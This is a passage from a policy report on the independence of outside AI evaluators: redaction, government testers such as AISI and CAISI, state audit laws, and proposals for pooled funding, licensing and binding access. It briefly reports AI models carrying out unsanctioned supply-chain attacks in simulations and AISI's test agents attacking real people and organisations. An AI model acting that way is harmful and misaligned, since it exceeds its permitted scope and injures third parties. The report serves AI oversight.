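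| Requests for data, models and interviews, with dates, answers and reasons | — | Refusals or delays rise after a critical report |
| Redactions by category, with the evaluator's objections | METR's November table | Unflattering facts go more often than equally sensitive flattering ones |
| First and final drafts | The two versions of the May review | Criticism softens without new evidence |
| Projects declined, abandoned or ended early, by either side | — | They cluster around subjects the company dislikes |

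A useful redaction record can be short. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still had to trust him on that, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

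The number of redactions means little without knowing how much access the evaluator had. Anthropic removed nothing from the light October review but removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more information that a competitor would want. A fair comparison would measure the share of sensitive material the company removed and whether it removed unflattering facts more often than flattering ones. Someone outside the company would have to read both kinds to judge that.

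Even complete logs would not include questions that evaluators thought of but never wrote down. An anonymous survey of current and former evaluators could cover what they had wanted to test and why they had not proposed it. People who left the field because of such pressure would be the hardest to reach, but their answers would probably be the most useful.

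## Government testers, and laws on who chooses, pays and publishes

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies agreed to it, and either could refuse next time. A government could remove that choice by testing models itself under a legal right of access. It could also pass laws on who chooses and pays outside evaluators and who publishes their findings. The European Union has gone furthest on access and Illinois on compulsory audits, but elsewhere developers can usually still refuse.

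### What public testers can demand

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The British government initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes its testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

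None of this gives AISI a right to see a model. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A company that disliked AISI's results could stop cooperating.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, started with much less money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026. CAISI also tests by agreement with the companies. In October 2026, federal agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency recommended independent testing of frontier systems, but the guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

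The EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. The Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Office can order an evaluation when documents have not settled whether a company complies with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, so it is more an investigator than a routine tester of new models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work covered research funding and the promotion of AI as well as safety.

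How freely public testers can publish is less clear. The summaries on AISI's list of publications up to the end of 2025 name only five models that it had evaluated, one from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Results on other models may have appeared in combined studies or the companies' own system cards, so their absence from the summaries doesn't prove that anyone suppressed them. But outsiders can't tell which results AISI held back, or whether a company asked it to.

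### The December report on OpenAI's models

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might have held out longer.

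AISI could not have done this test with an ordinary account. OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the cyber safeguards off, and AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November. The report came out about two weeks after the launch, too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model on its first day. The report covers only OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other companies' models, but to get comparable results it would need those companies to switch off their safeguards too.

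The finding was alarming but not unwelcome to OpenAI, which had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability itself. AISI's report from 28 September is a better test of its independence. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Six weeks later OpenAI gave AISI the next model before release. As with METR, one case can't show what AISI chose not to pursue.

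AISI has also disclosed its own mistakes. After its agents attacked real people and organisations during the summer tests, it published an incident report, a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and an account of its security changes and the work still to do. By contrast, Irregular would not say whether its own testing failure had affected other clients. A public body risks less by disclosing such failures because it has no customers to lose.

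### Governments that buy and promote AI

Publicly funded testers rely on ministers instead of developers, and ministers have their own interests in AI. In the announcement that praised AISI's testers, the UK government also called AI central to its "mission of national renewal". The government is also a potential customer. The government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how its Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring the use of frontier models to defend public services, and cites AISI's evaluations of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

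A government that buys AI products has good reason to want accurate tests, since it will suffer if the products fail. It resembles an investor paying for a bond rating. A government that wants AI companies to invest and build in its country is closer to the issuer of the bond, because a damaging report could drive those companies away.

There is no public evidence that a minister has changed an AISI finding, but ministers can redirect a whole institute. In 2025 the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. The same year, the US Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name and told the institute to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

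In summer 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Other researchers have found a similar lag, so the result is probably right. It was also easy for both governments to publish. Publishing a damaging report on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

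### Seven laws and proposals compared

To make evaluators independent of developers, a law has to settle who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who decides what the evaluator can access and who controls publication. Few laws do this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices but not to undergo audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

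Several newer American laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against set criteria. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues for all the American measures except Illinois's, and gives their status as of October 2026. A dash means Kalkar and colleagues mention no rule in their summary.

| Measure and status | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets access | Who controls publication |
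|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, 2025 | Company, by its own criteria | Company gives free access; fees — | Company, within the Code's terms | Evaluator, if it follows certain rules |
| California SB 813: enacted September 2026 | State designates IVOs; nobody has to hire one | — | — | — |
| California AB 1405: enacted September 2026 | State registers AI auditors by 2029 | — | — | — |
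| Connecticut HB 5222: passed May 2026 | State approves up to five IVOs; companies volunteer | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315: signed July 2026 | Developer | Developer; pay can't depend on results | Auditor gets what is "reasonably necessary"; developer sets security rules | Developer, within limits on redaction |
| FRONTIER AI Act: in Congress since July 2026 | Commerce Department licenses IVOs; choice among them — | — | — | — |
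| Great American AI Act: federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI licenses IVOs; choice among them — | — | — | — |

The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to evaluate those models. Signatories also promise outside evaluations, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is reasonable given the shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help end that shortage.

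California's laws create lists of evaluators without requiring any developer to use them. An organisation must show expertise, independence and documented methods to earn a designation under SB 813. A designation could help a buyer or insurer tell a serious evaluator from a poor one, but METR would still need Anthropic's consent to evaluate Claude.

Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This should attract companies that expect lawsuits. It also makes a pass more valuable, so it matters more that companies can't pick the most lenient of the five IVOs.

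The two federal proposals would require assessments every six months. The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would help an evaluator such as Transluce, which has no public promise from OpenAI not to sue over an unfavourable report. But it would also protect an evaluator that carelessly declared a dangerous model safe. The draft would override some state AI laws, possibly including the Illinois audit rules.

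### How an Illinois audit will work

Illinois is the only American state in the table that will force a developer to undergo an audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit proceeds as follows:

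1. The developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
2. The auditor receives all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies.
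3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The right to see documents is an improvement, since invited testers have had to negotiate for them. But the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, as Gujarat's factories could under their old rules. The law also does not define "financial interest". If a court took the term to mean only shares, Accenture could audit Anthropic despite their joint business group.

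The audit has a narrower purpose than METR's or AISI's work. The law requires a developer to write and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover topics listed in the law, including the risks of using models internally, but the developer decides how strict it is. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that followed a weak plan. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies.

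Industry opponents objected that the Illinois bill gave auditors too much discretion. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, said it would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations". Auditors check companies against the companies' own written promises, which partly addresses that objection but lets the companies set the standard they are judged by. The Republican leader in the state senate had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added the competence requirements, but the law names no body to check whether an auditor meets them.

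The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why. This right to redact is much narrower than OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information from Transluce's report. But the state also receives a redacted copy, so its officials may be unable to check whether the redactions were justified.

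The penalties are small. A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing every 13 minutes. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

The law may also miss many important models. A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations brings a company under the law, but the company's plan, and therefore the audit, need not cover models below that threshold. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

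Employees who speak to the auditor get little protection. The law bars retaliation against safety staff who tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but it doesn't cover staff who tell only the auditor. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after he had worked with METR, could not rely on this protection for what he told an outside evaluator.

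OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois will let a developer comply with its law by following a federal one only if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits. The October federal guidance does not seem to qualify, because it only recommends testing.

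### Which harms the laws cover

The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a hiring tool built on a frontier model wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants, the harm would fall outside this definition, however much income they lost.

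Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover everyday uses too. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe on about the same scale. They think the need for an outside assessment depends on how a model is used, so the same model may need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Connecticut's pilot comes closest to this, since its IVOs will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards.

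The objection to a wider scope is that too few people are qualified. Rough arithmetic suggests that the shortage matters more for everyday uses than for frontier models. Apollo's work at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. If six developers each needed two assessments of that size a year, they would need 24 full-time people in total, fewer than AISI had on its technical team in May 2024. But assessing 2,000 uses of AI in hiring, lending and medicine, at a tenth of a person-year each, would take another 200 people, many with knowledge of those fields.

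Starting with frontier developers is therefore reasonable while the field is small. But the field's current size is a poor reason to permanently limit what evaluators may examine to catastrophic risks, because legislators would later have to amend the law to widen the definition. Kalkar and colleagues also accept that existing regulators and companies' own tests will be enough for many uses.

### A pooled fund

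Illinois forbids payment that depends on an audit's result, but the developer still picks the auditor and pays the bill. Kalkar and colleagues propose to separate these roles with a compulsory fund, which would work in six steps:

1. A law requires developers to pay fees in advance, on a scale that reflects how much evaluation their models need.
2. An administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help to govern collects the money, under a budget that a public body approves.
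3. Licensed evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and how.
4. A committee rejects bids that fall short on method, expertise or security, then compares the costs of the rest. If several are good enough, it can rotate the work among them.
5. The developer may object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but may not choose a replacement.
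6. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings. Finding more faults earns no bonus.

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million per assessment, and a harsh report would cut its chance of being rehired by the same developer from 90 to 50 percent. The harsh report then costs it an expected $800,000. If an administrator instead rotates the work among five evaluators, the evaluator's chance of getting the next job is 20 percent whether or not its report is harsh, which removes that cost. The evaluator would then have to satisfy the administrator, which would consider past quality reviews when assigning work.

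Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto this spending. The repeat measurements in Gujarat served a similar purpose.

The American precedents support collecting fees better than they support assigning evaluators. Public companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay those auditors. Drug companies pay fees for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they also fund many of the trials the agency reviews, and sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent for assigning evaluators, because it can order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays.

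A voluntary fund would be weaker because developers could decline to refill it after a bad year of evaluations. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to finance the board and cannot take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust.

Illinois already makes large frontier developers share the state's costs of administering the Act. Legislators could have funded the audits the same way and had the state choose the auditors.

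### Licences that can be lost

A fund that assigns evaluators needs a way to exclude incompetent or biased ones. Kalkar and colleagues would give this job to an oversight body that does no evaluations itself. It would license organisations for particular kinds of work, so a licence to evaluate classroom tutoring software would not also cover testing a model's hacking skills. The body would inspect a random sample of finished evaluations, and any that had major consequences or drew credible complaints.

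An evaluator would have to correct small errors by a deadline and redo unsupported work at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and its licence would come under review. The Ohio bill, introduced in December 2025, has a simpler rule that would let the state revoke a licence if the holder lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could also revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They also propose that every audit state, on a four-level scale, how much confidence readers can place in it. The first level matches the best current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon adopt the second, which requires more private information and less reliance on the company's word. The third and fourth levels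 are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Illinois audits, by contrast, happen once a year, while leading developers release a new model about every two months on average.

Their scheme is less definite about who pays than Kalkar and colleagues' is. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. They would use insurance and government purchasing to encourage companies to accept audits. Purchasing rules could take effect quickly because an agency can require an audit before it buys a model, but the agency that wants the model would have a say in how strict the audit must be.

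Licensing can also protect the organisations that already have licences. If officials write the standards in consultation with the few existing evaluators, the standards will tend to describe how those evaluators work. A new group with an unusual method, or without money for a compliance department, might never qualify. Kalkar and colleagues suggest lighter paperwork for small organisations, grants for new entrants, and rotation that does not favour incumbents. These measures would help with the costs, but a group with an unusual method would still have to convince the licensing body to accept it.

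Nobody has yet established which methods deserve a licence. The field has no agreed test of an evaluator's competence and few validated ways to measure scheming or loss of control. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose starting with checks on things an inspector can verify now, such as expertise and quality management, and adding requirements as the science improves. They would also require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question.

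Licensing makes evaluators dependent on whoever grants the licence. Under the Great American AI Act, evaluators would need approval from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the department promotes American industry. An evaluator that took no money from OpenAI could still hesitate to embarrass a company the department was promoting. This is another reason to put the licensing body outside government. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, as a precedent.

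### Binding decisions on access

A licensed and well-paid evaluator still needs information from the developer. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator would record a plan before testing, stating the question, the model version, the methods and the information it needed. The oversight body would check that the request was proportionate to the risk. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a final, legally binding decision.

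In the autumn, Anthropic dropped a check of its compute for safety work. Under binding arbitration, METR could have insisted on that check. Anthropic might have offered quarterly totals instead of detailed records, and the arbitrator would have decided whether the totals were enough. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should be able to examine how computing power is allocated.

If the developer still did not provide the information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This protects against a developer that would accept losing a dispute over access to avoid revealing a fault. The report would have to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess.

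The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers request data from large online platforms. Researchers must show that the data is necessary and proportionate, and a platform can propose other data that would serve the same purpose. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system, so it could not give the state's auditor complete and timely records. A law on AI evaluation would therefore need to bind the developer as well as the organisation using its model.

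Arbitration has to be fast. If a dispute lasted two months, the developer might release a newer model before the evaluator saw the old one's records. Deadlines would help, as would an early ruling on the kinds of information evaluators request most often.

Developers' strongest objection to compulsory access is that it would increase the number of evaluators who could leak secrets. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check evaluators' security in advance, restrict copying, and revoke the licence of anyone who mishandles secrets. AISI's summer incident shows that tests run by a public body can also be insecure, so government testers should meet the same requirements.

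### Who reads the results

Much of the conflict over redaction arises because one report has to serve both the public and people who need to see secrets. Kalkar and colleagues propose different versions for different readers:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The company under evaluation and the oversight body | The full report and supporting records |
| Regulators and courts, if the company has to correct something | The full report and records, under the same security rules |
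| Arbitrators and expert panels | The parts relevant to the dispute before them |
| A business using the model | Findings about its own system, without the developer's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluator assessed, the overall result and its limitations, along with combined trends |

The main improvement over Illinois is that officials would see material withheld from the public. If a developer removed an embarrassing monitoring failure from its public statement and called it a trade secret, the oversight body could compare the statement with the full report. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving unredacted reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

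The public would receive the least information. If the law allowed evaluators to publish only a short official statement, readers would learn less than they did from METR's redacted November report on Anthropic. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the statement as a minimum and letting evaluators publish anything else that did not reveal a protected secret.

The developer could correct faults and dispute findings before the matter closed. A panel of other licensed evaluators, paid from the fund's reserve, would examine technical disagreements, and any left unresolved would stay in the record. Unless the public statement also had to mention them, readers might see a favourable overall result without learning that the evaluator and the developer still disagreed about a fault.
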